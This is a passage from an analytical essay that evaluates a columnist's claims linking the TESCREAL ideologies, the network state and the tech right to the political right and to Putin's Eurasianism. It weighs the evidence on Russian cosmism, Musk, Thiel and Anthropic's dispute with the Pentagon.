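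This is a good reply to the picture of people coolly sacrificing the living for the unborn. But Brennan also says it's hard to find a principled point at which to stop following the theory's conclusions. This means a believer's restraint comes from modesty or ordinary decency rather than from the theory, and a person with little modesty or decency would have less to hold them back.

Bankman-Fried had planned to make a fortune and give it away. Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. Both points are fair, but condemning the fraud after it collapsed doesn't show whether the movement's ideas made it easier for him to excuse. The fraud alone doesn't show that they did, because plenty of financiers have stolen from customers without any theory about the future.

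Even if Troy were right about ends and means, authoritarianism wouldn't follow. A campaigner might bend any rule for a cause and still want elections. Other people reject democracy without mentioning future generations. One is Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who has argued for replacing it with something like a monarchy. A few early rationalists were drawn to Yarvin's ideas and started a group called More Right to discuss reactionary politics. More recently, a LessWrong commenter complained of meeting Yarvin and Hanania at rationalist parties. These contacts are better evidence for Troy than anything in his column, but they involve a small minority, and they don't show that the wish to protect future people led anyone to Yarvin.

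### Birth rates, the manosphere and Ayn Rand

Troy also ties the bundle to the right through three briefer comparisons. One is with pro-natalism, the view that people should have more children. There is a better argument for this link than Musk's opinions. As Torres explained to Midlane, a longtermist who thinks that more happy lives make the universe better has a reason to want as many people as possible to exist. But most of the people in such calculations live in computer simulations in the far future, so the theory gives less support for having babies now than it might seem to. Rationalists also don't seem eager to have children. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 83% of respondents had no children and only a third planned to have any, or any more, although half were 31 or younger.

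The manosphere is a loose collection of online groups for men, many of them hostile to feminism. Troy calls it "near-adjacent" to TESCREAL, and Bentham's Bulldog also objects to the lack of evidence for this. Troy is right that the movements are mostly male. Men made up 69% of effective altruists in the 2024 survey and an even larger share of LessWrong's respondents. But the LessWrong respondents included 14 transgender women and 18 cisgender women, and a fifth of all respondents preferred polyamorous relationships. The movements and the manosphere may share some readers, but LessWrong's respondents are not much like the users of a men's rights forum.

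Troy's joke about Ayn Rand running a homeless services programme annoyed Bentham's Bulldog most. The blogger replies that Rand opposed charitable giving entirely, whereas Singer thinks people should give away everything they don't need. That is an overstatement, since Rand objected to charity as a moral duty and not to every act of it, but her view is still nearly the opposite of effective altruism. Her real connection is with extropianism, the first E in TESCREAL, whose followers put *Atlas Shrugged* on their official reading list, as Torres told Midlane.

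The blanket example before the joke may also have a source. Troy writes that effective altruists would direct resources to particular people according to their long-term effect on the world. The blogger suspects he was thinking of the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, which argued that saving a life in a rich country may do more for the far future than saving one in a poor country. The argument is disturbing, and Troy could have made a serious case against it. But it is about longtermism, and effective altruism's global health charities do roughly the reverse by sending money and medicine to the poorest people they can find.

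### The network state

Since 2023 Troy has relied much less on TESCREAL in his writing about the tech right. His main subject has been the network state, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea that a community can form online, build up shared rules and money, acquire land in various places, and eventually seek diplomatic recognition as a country. Srinivasan had been moving towards this idea for years. The Japan Times (2024) traces his fame to a 2013 talk about Silicon Valley's "ultimate exit" from the United States, and he published a book on the network state in 2022. That November he promoted it on the podcast of Andreessen's firm, where he and Smith asked whether networks, which had already changed companies, might come to rival states (*Balaji Srinivasan on The Network State*, 2022). In a blurb for the book, which Turner repeats in *2028*, Andreessen praised the rate at which Srinivasan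 produces good new ideas.

Troy attended the first network state conference, in Amsterdam in October 2023. He wrote about it in *Decoding the "Network State"*, which appeared in his own publication, America2.news, shortly before Trump's second term began. As Troy presents it, Srinivasan's pitch is that people whose government serves them badly should be able to switch to another. Troy thinks this is an old idea combined with new technology. He traces it to the economist Milton Friedman, whose 1980 book *Free to Choose* argued for extending markets into welfare and education, and then to Friedman's grandson Patri, who promoted floating settlements in international waters with Thiel's backing. He also discusses Yarvin, charter cities in Honduras, and the "Freedom Cities" that Trump's campaign had proposed.

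None of the seven TESCREAL ideologies appears in this history. Troy traces the politics of Thiel, Musk and Srinivasan to a libertarian tradition decades older than longtermism, much as the reader who commented on his 2023 column had suggested. This account is more convincing than the column's, and it makes the acronym look unnecessary for explaining the tech right.

Troy argues that the network state is undemocratic and helps America's adversaries. He calls its experiments in governing by cryptocurrency "country club democracy", open only to people who already know their way around. This objection seems weak against a group of volunteers who live on land nobody else wants and could leave, but it is much stronger where other people already live. Troy describes a plan for San Francisco in which loyal "grays" would wear symbols to recognise each other. He credits it to Garry Tan, who runs the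 start-up incubator Y Combinator, but the plan was Srinivasan's, and Duran had described it in an article that Troy links to.

Troy bases his claim about adversaries on two speakers in Amsterdam who predicted trouble for the dollar. One wanted a return to gold, and the other praised a gold-backed currency for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Russia and China. Troy himself says that most of the talks at these conferences were about shared housing and meetups. He also compares the two speakers' ideas with the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, but the comparison mainly conveys his opinion of gold and does little to explain what is wrong with it.

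No supporter of the network state appears to have answered Troy by name, but Srinivasan has rejected the label "tech right." He argues that technology is a political force of its own, currently to the right of the Democrats but possibly soon to the left of the Republicans. The Point reported that supporters at a gathering in Austin called the network state the natural heir to a failing system of nation states.

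Journalists and academics have been more critical, though they have mostly worked separately from Troy. For The Nerd Reich's *The Network State*, Duran interviewed Brooke Harrington, a sociologist who studies offshore finance, and Dave Karpf, a media scholar who had written a long review of Srinivasan's book. Troy credits Duran with covering the movement's influence in San Francisco in more detail than he himself does.

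Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence contractor Palantir, has made a charge like Troy's from within the tech right. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, reported that he and Srinivasan quarrelled in a private group chat in April 2025. Srinivasan wouldn't join in the group's hostility to China, and Lonsdale accused him of "insane CCP thinking". Lonsdale's complaint lends a little support to Troy's worry about adversaries. It also shows that people on the tech right disagree about which side of a geopolitical struggle they are on, so it is hard to assign them all to one camp.

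### The second Trump administration and Anthropic

Trump's second term provides both Troy's best evidence and some of the best evidence against him. Musk ran DOGE, and David Sacks, a former investor, took charge of AI policy. Troy had correctly warned that powerful technologists were moving right when many people still thought of Silicon Valley as liberal.

But the administration soon came into conflict with effective altruists. It shut down USAID, the American foreign aid agency. A commenter in the discussion that jenn started recalls that many people on the Effective Altruism Forum were shocked and unprepared. The commenter also remembers several posts making an effective altruist case for Trump before the election, so some in the movement had hoped for better. Sacks repeatedly attacked Anthropic, the large AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism.

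In 2026 the hostility led to a legal fight. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

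This is hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruism is merging with the right. Troy judges an ideology by whether it strengthens liberal democracy, and a company that won't help a government watch its own citizens does rather well on that test. Anthropic's behaviour doesn't make it left-wing, since it was willing to work with the military and objected only to certain uses. A more cynical reader might think Anthropic was trying to keep power over its product, which is roughly what the Pentagon argued, but on that reading, too, Anthropic and the administration are rivals.

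## The claimed link to Russia and the charge of conspiracy theory

Troy's claim that TESCREAL fits Putin's agenda depends on a good deal of Russian intellectual history, which his column covers in two short paragraphs about Russian cosmism.

### Russian cosmism and modern cosmism

Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, thought that death was everyone's enemy and that humanity's main duty was to defeat it. He took the Christian promise of resurrection literally, and wanted people to use science to become immortal and to bring back everybody who had ever lived. He believed that the dust of the dead had scattered through the universe, so their descendants would have to go into space to collect it. Taylor Genovese writes in *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism* that two of Fyodorov's friends printed 480 copies of his writings after he died and gave them away.

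Two well-known scientists developed similar ideas. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) worked out the mathematics of rocket flight. Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), who founded geochemistry, thought that life had transformed a dead planet into a "biosphere" and that human thought was transforming it again into a "noosphere" (from the Greek for "mind"). He expected people to put loyalty to the planet above loyalty to nations, and hoped they might one day live on sunlight and air.

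According to The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, a group of Soviet intellectuals brought these writers together under the name "Russian cosmism" much later, in the 1970s. Russian cosmism is therefore itself a bundle that others assembled, and scholars still disagree about whether it was ever a single school.

Gebru and Torres mean the modern cosmism that Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, which is about merging with machines and spreading through space. Brennan also reads the C in TESCREAL this way, and calls cosmism "a near-synonym to extropianism".

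Troy's argument needs both senses of "cosmism", but he never mentions that he has changed the meaning. Modern cosmism plausibly belongs with transhumanism and the rest of the bundle, but it has no particular connection to the Kremlin. Russian cosmism is obviously connected to Russia, but Troy has to show for himself that it belongs in the bundle, because Gebru and Torres were writing about modern cosmism.

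### How Eurasianists used Vernadsky

Eurasianism is a Russian political doctrine that treats Russia as a separate civilisation opposed to the liberal, Atlantic West. Its most prominent advocate today is the far-right philosopher Alexander Dugin. Troy doesn't explain how cosmism leads to Eurasianism, but Genovese does, and his history would have helped the column.

The connection is the historian Lev Gumilyov. Vernadsky had argued that humanity can't be separated from nature, and Gumilyov concluded from this that each ethnic group gets its character from the land it lives on. He also believed that radiation from the sun or outer space gives some leaders a drive to conquer by causing small mutations in them. He thought the peoples of the Eurasian steppe, Russians among them, were destined to rule weaker ones. Dugin based his own version of Eurasianism on Gumilyov's.

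The ideas of Vernadsky, a cosmist, did influence Eurasianism, but only after Gumilyov had nearly reversed them. Vernadsky wanted people to outgrow their national loyalties. His ideas also reached Dugin without passing through any of the other six movements in TESCREAL.

### Troy's chain

Troy claims that cosmism is fundamental to Russian nationalism, that Vernadsky deeply influenced Putin's chief of staff, that Tsiolkovsky deeply influenced Musk, and that longtermism mixes Russian cosmism with effective altruism. From this he concludes that the TESCREAL bundle is "integral to the Eurasianist worldview".

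A link between two groups can mean that one took ideas from the other, that they think alike without any contact, that they want the same outcome for different reasons, or that they have agreed to work together. Troy moves between these meanings without saying so, but evidence that two groups think alike isn't evidence that they are working together.

Troy's claim about nationalism is well supported. His own evidence is only that Laruelle gave cosmism the first chapter of her book, but there is better evidence. In 1994 the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, Vladimir Rubanov, proposed cosmism as the basis of the country's national identity. The Izborsky Club, a nationalist think tank that receives some funding from Putin's administration, has promoted cosmism since the club's founding in 2012. In 2019 the head of the Constitutional Court quoted an advocate of cosmism in a speech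 and spoke of "universal salvation". Cosmism hasn't always suited the Russian state, though. Many early Soviet cosmists supported Trotsky, and Stalin's government persecuted them.

The claim about Vaino also has some basis. Before he became Putin's chief of staff in 2016, an article appeared under his name about a "Nooscope", a device for studying humanity's collective consciousness. Stuttaford, in *Moscow Calling*, calls the article bizarre and allows that someone else may have written it on Vaino's behalf. The article shows an interest in the noosphere, but that does not establish that Vaino was "deeply influenced", and it is weak evidence of how he runs his office.

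The word is also fairly common in Russia. The Environment & Society Portal describes its return in high-level legislation and in discussions of corporate responsibility, where supporters of environmental and social standards quote Vernadsky to show that the standards weren't "imposed by the West". An official who uses the word may therefore have no larger scheme in mind.

Troy's only evidence that Tsiolkovsky influenced Musk is that Tsiolkovsky developed the formulae needed for rocketry. Tsiolkovsky's best-known equation gives the speed a rocket can gain, based on its exhaust speed and the share of its weight that is fuel. Every rocket engineer relies on it, and using it doesn't require a belief in resurrecting the dead. Even if Musk also admires Tsiolkovsky's philosophy, that wouldn't connect him to Putin.

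The weakest claim is the one about longtermism, for which Troy cites nothing. Longtermism and Fyodorov's philosophy both look forward to settling space, and The Conversation notes that some Western transhumanists regard Fyodorov as a prophet of their own quest for immortality. But longtermists care about people who haven't been born, whereas Fyodorov wanted sons to give up sex and parenthood and devote themselves to resurrecting their fathers. Troy writes in the same passage that longtermism leads to a strong pro-natalist stance, which is the opposite of what Fyodorov wanted.

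This gap damages the argument most, because longtermism is the only one of the six ideologies other than cosmism that Troy traces to Russian cosmism. Even if he were right about Laruelle, Vaino and Musk, he would have shown only that some Russian nationalists like cosmism and that Musk likes a cosmist, which wouldn't support any conclusion about effective altruists.

### The Izborsky Club's view of Musk

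The Izborsky Club considers cosmism and transhumanism opposed, and devoted an issue of its journal to the contrast in November 2020. In its view, transhumanists want to free the individual from human nature by merging people with machines, while cosmists want to make humanity more spiritual and fulfil the biblical promise of resurrection. The club associates transhumanism with the West and names Musk as one of the movement's advocates.

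The group wants Russia to have advanced technology, but in the service of Orthodox tradition and under an authoritarian state with a collectivist economy, on Stalin's model. It objects to Silicon Valley for being libertarian and cosmopolitan. On this evidence, an imperialist and anti-Western group with friends in the Kremlin, the sort Troy has in mind, regards Musk and transhumanism as opponents.

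The club also groups things carelessly, counting feminism, globalisation and sustainable development as transhumanism because they all depart from its idea of a traditional society. Bentham's Bulldog complains about this kind of made-up set, though here the hostility runs in the opposite direction. The club's opinion doesn't settle what Musk believes, and groups that denounce each other can still have interests in common. But it is strong evidence that transhumanism, at least, isn't integral to Eurasianism, since people whose politics are very close to Eurasianism reject transhumanism by name.

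### Objections from effective altruists and rationalists

In *Against TESCREALISM*, Bentham's Bulldog reports knowing no transhumanist, effective altruist or rationalist who is pro-Putin. The blogger adds that the posts about Putin on the Effective Altruism Forum discuss how his invasion of Ukraine has made the end of the world more likely. Brennan's defence of Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war is consistent with this, since it uses NATO's help for Ukraine as an example of a risk worth taking.

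These are good reasons to think the movements don't support Putin, but Troy didn't quite say that they do. He wrote of an "alignment" with Putin's agenda, and people can help a government they detest. Environmentalists who closed nuclear plants in Germany increased the country's need for other fuels, including Russian gas, whatever they thought of Putin. Troy would have to show that buying malaria nets or worrying about AI similarly helps Russia, but he doesn't explain how it would.

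Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said in December 2024 on the podcast episode *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka*, "I've never in my life met a Cosmist", although he had worked among these groups for about ten years and was "apparently" great friends with cosmists. He was responding to the acronym and didn't mention Troy. He conceded that the term addresses a real problem, because he has no short name for his own circle, which he calls the extended rationalist, effective altruist, AI-safety and existential-risk ecosystem. But he thinks the term's inventors meant it to smear people.

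How much Habryka's remark proves depends on what "cosmist" means. If Brennan is right that modern cosmism is nearly the same as extropianism, Habryka has probably met many people who hold cosmist views but don't use the word. The remark is a better answer to Troy, because a philosophy about resurrecting one's ancestors is hard to miss. If it were part of longtermism, someone in Habryka's position would probably have met someone who believed in it.

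### Evidence on Troy's side

Genovese argues that cosmist ideas motivate much of today's technological capitalism. He sees them in the private space programmes of Musk and Jeff Bezos, and in Musk's company Neuralink, whose ultimate goal he takes to be moving human consciousness into machines. He thinks this may be the first time since the Soviet space programme that anyone has seriously pursued Fyodorov's dreams.

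His most striking comparison is about blood transfusions. Aleksandr Bogdanov, a Bolshevik and science fiction writer, hoped that blood exchanges between young and old comrades would prolong life and bring people closer to communism. He took part in 11 exchanges and died in 1928 after another, with a student who had malaria and tuberculosis. Nearly a century later, an American company, Ambrosia, was selling infusions of young people's blood for $8,000 to $12,000.

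In his doctoral dissertation, *Dark Cosmism*, Genovese (2023) writes that he is not "claiming a direct connection between Fyodorov and American capitalists". He calls the links "elective affinities", the sociologist Max Weber's term for ideas that suit each other and tend to turn up together. He does identify one route the ideas could have taken, a Soviet–American exchange programme at the Esalen Institute in California, where participants discussed cosmic immortality. But he doesn't show that anyone took those ideas to Silicon Valley. He is also unreliable on effective altruism, calling Yudkowsky its "spiritual founder". His work makes a good case that the ideas are similar, but Troy's account needs evidence that one influenced the other.

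Maria Engström presents more recent and more directly political evidence in *The Dark Enlightenment and the Return of Political Theology*. The Dark Enlightenment, also known as neoreaction, is an anti-democratic movement named after a 2012 manifesto by the British philosopher Nick Land. Engström counts Yarvin and Thiel among its main thinkers and compares them with the Russian far right.

She finds the closest parallel in Thiel. He and Dugin both write about the *katechon*, a force in Christian theology that holds back the Antichrist, and both took the idea from the German jurist Carl Schmitt. Thiel has also discussed a story about the Antichrist by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, which is better evidence of Russian influence on an American investor than anything in Troy's column. Dugin says that Thiel's representatives met him before the pandemic to discuss Eurasianism, among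 other things, and that a meeting with Thiel himself in Moscow was being planned. If true, this would show contact as well as similar ideas, but Dugin has an obvious interest in seeming important to American billionaires.

In June 2025 Dugin's institute held a Forum of the Future in Moscow. The speakers and guests included Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, the American broadcaster Alex Jones and Musk's father, Errol. The institute's report for the event combined missions to Mars with autocracy and a sacred head of state, cited Thiel on the slow pace of invention, and praised Trump's movement as a sign that the West was turning against liberalism. Engström calls it the first official forum of the Russian and American Dark Enlightenment. That seems overstated, since her list of participants doesn't include Thiel, Yarvin or Land. The forum shows that part of the Russian elite wants an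 alliance with the American tech right, but it is hardly evidence that the tech right has accepted. Engström herself mentions that Palantir, the company Thiel co-founded, has helped Ukraine since the first days of the war.

Troy could fairly say that this supports his broader suspicion. It is weaker support for his claim about TESCREAL, because neoreaction isn't one of the seven ideologies. Thiel, the American whose theology comes closest to Dugin's, is also an enemy of Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people in the bundle. Thiel expects the Antichrist to gain power by frightening people about the end of the world and offering global government as the cure, and he has put Yudkowsky on the Antichrist's side.

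### Troy's later statements about Musk

In an online thread in November 2024, Troy said that Musk was aligned with Putin's noosphere agenda. This claim is narrower and easier to test than the one in the column, because it concerns one man rather than seven ideologies.

Troy set out the evidence more fully a few months later, in America 2.0's *What's “Love” Got to Do with Putin's Policy Agenda?*. He writes that Putin presented the noosphere as a basis for sustainable development as early as 2000. He also quotes a 2014 speech to the Russian Geographical Society in which Putin called love "the meaning of our whole life". The Catholic thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin developed the idea of the noosphere with Vernadsky and Édouard Le Roy in Paris in the 1920s. Teilhard thought that love would bring the noosphere about, and Troy believes Putin was alluding to this. Musk has said that he bought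 Twitter to help humanity, "which he loves". On 16 November 2024 he went to a cage fight wearing a pendant that Troy takes to represent the Omega Point, Teilhard's name for the arrival of the noosphere.

Politicians and businessmen talk about love for many reasons, and a pendant shaped like a Greek letter could mean many things. Even if Troy is right that the pendant refers to the Omega Point, that idea comes from a French Jesuit, not from Russian cosmism. Troy also treats "sustainable development" as a frequent sign of the noospheric agenda, but the Izborsky Club counts it among the Western ideas that Russia should resist.

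Troy seems to have noticed some of the difficulty. Near the end of the article, he writes that it is "impossible to know" what makes each of these men talk about love, and that Musk and Trump may just be taking advantage of a changing culture. This sensible caution leaves very little of the claim that Musk is aligned with Putin's agenda, except in the loose sense that Troy thinks both men would rather rule than be voted out.

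### Is it a conspiracy theory?

A conspiracy theory explains events as the result of a group's secret, coordinated plan. Bentham's Bulldog comes close to accusing Troy of holding such a theory, comparing the TESCREAL grouping to the threads on a conspiracy board and joking about futurists who meet in secret bars to plot the creation of digital minds.

Most of Troy's sentences clearly don't fit the definition. He writes that the seven ideologies "overlap in their history and ideology" and form a "convergent Venn diagram", and neither phrase implies that anyone planned anything. "Actively merging" with right-wing movements can happen in public and without a leader. "Integral to the Eurasianist worldview" is about which ideas go together, and people can be in "alignment" with Putin's agenda without knowing it.

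Two of Troy's other sentences come closer to alleging a conspiracy. He writes that information warfare "seeks to bifurcate the world", which implies that somebody is trying to do this, but he doesn't name the people responsible or suggest that effective altruists are among them. He also warns that alarmists will use fear of AI as a cudgel to bring in sweeping reforms. This attributes a plan to a group, but the plan isn't secret, since Yudkowsky published his in Time. As Brennan says in reply to Torres, it "isn't a dark conspiracy for a movement to try to achieve its goals".

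The column isn't a conspiracy theory, but its method will remind some readers of one. It moves from a chapter heading to an official's reading habits to a rocket scientist, and treats each association as a step in a proof. The later article comes closer to conspiracy theory because Troy reads ordinary things, such as a pendant or the phrase "sustainable development", as hidden signals to insiders. Even there, he doesn't claim that Musk and Putin have agreed on anything.

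Calling Troy's argument about Russia a conspiracy theory would not refute it, even if the label fit. Governments, including Russia's, do run secret operations, and a claim about one should be judged like any other claim. Troy's argument is weak because the evidence for its most important steps is thin or missing.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended TESCREAL's critics against an essay that had called them conspiracy theorists. The commenter thought the accusation was made in bad faith, because the overlaps between transhumanists, extropians, singularitarians, rationalists and effective altruists were obvious, and all those labels would apply to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The commenter asked, "Is it a conspiracy theory to loosely categorise people in an unflattering manner?" and called such word-twisting normal in politics. Another user agreed that TESCREAL is "definitely a real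 thing", but thought it was mostly good.

The commenter is right about the definition, and the defence works well for Gebru and Torres. The comment doesn't mention Troy, and the defence is weaker for him because the commenter agrees that including cosmism "is a stretch". Cosmism is the one TESCREAL ideology essential to Troy's argument about Russia.
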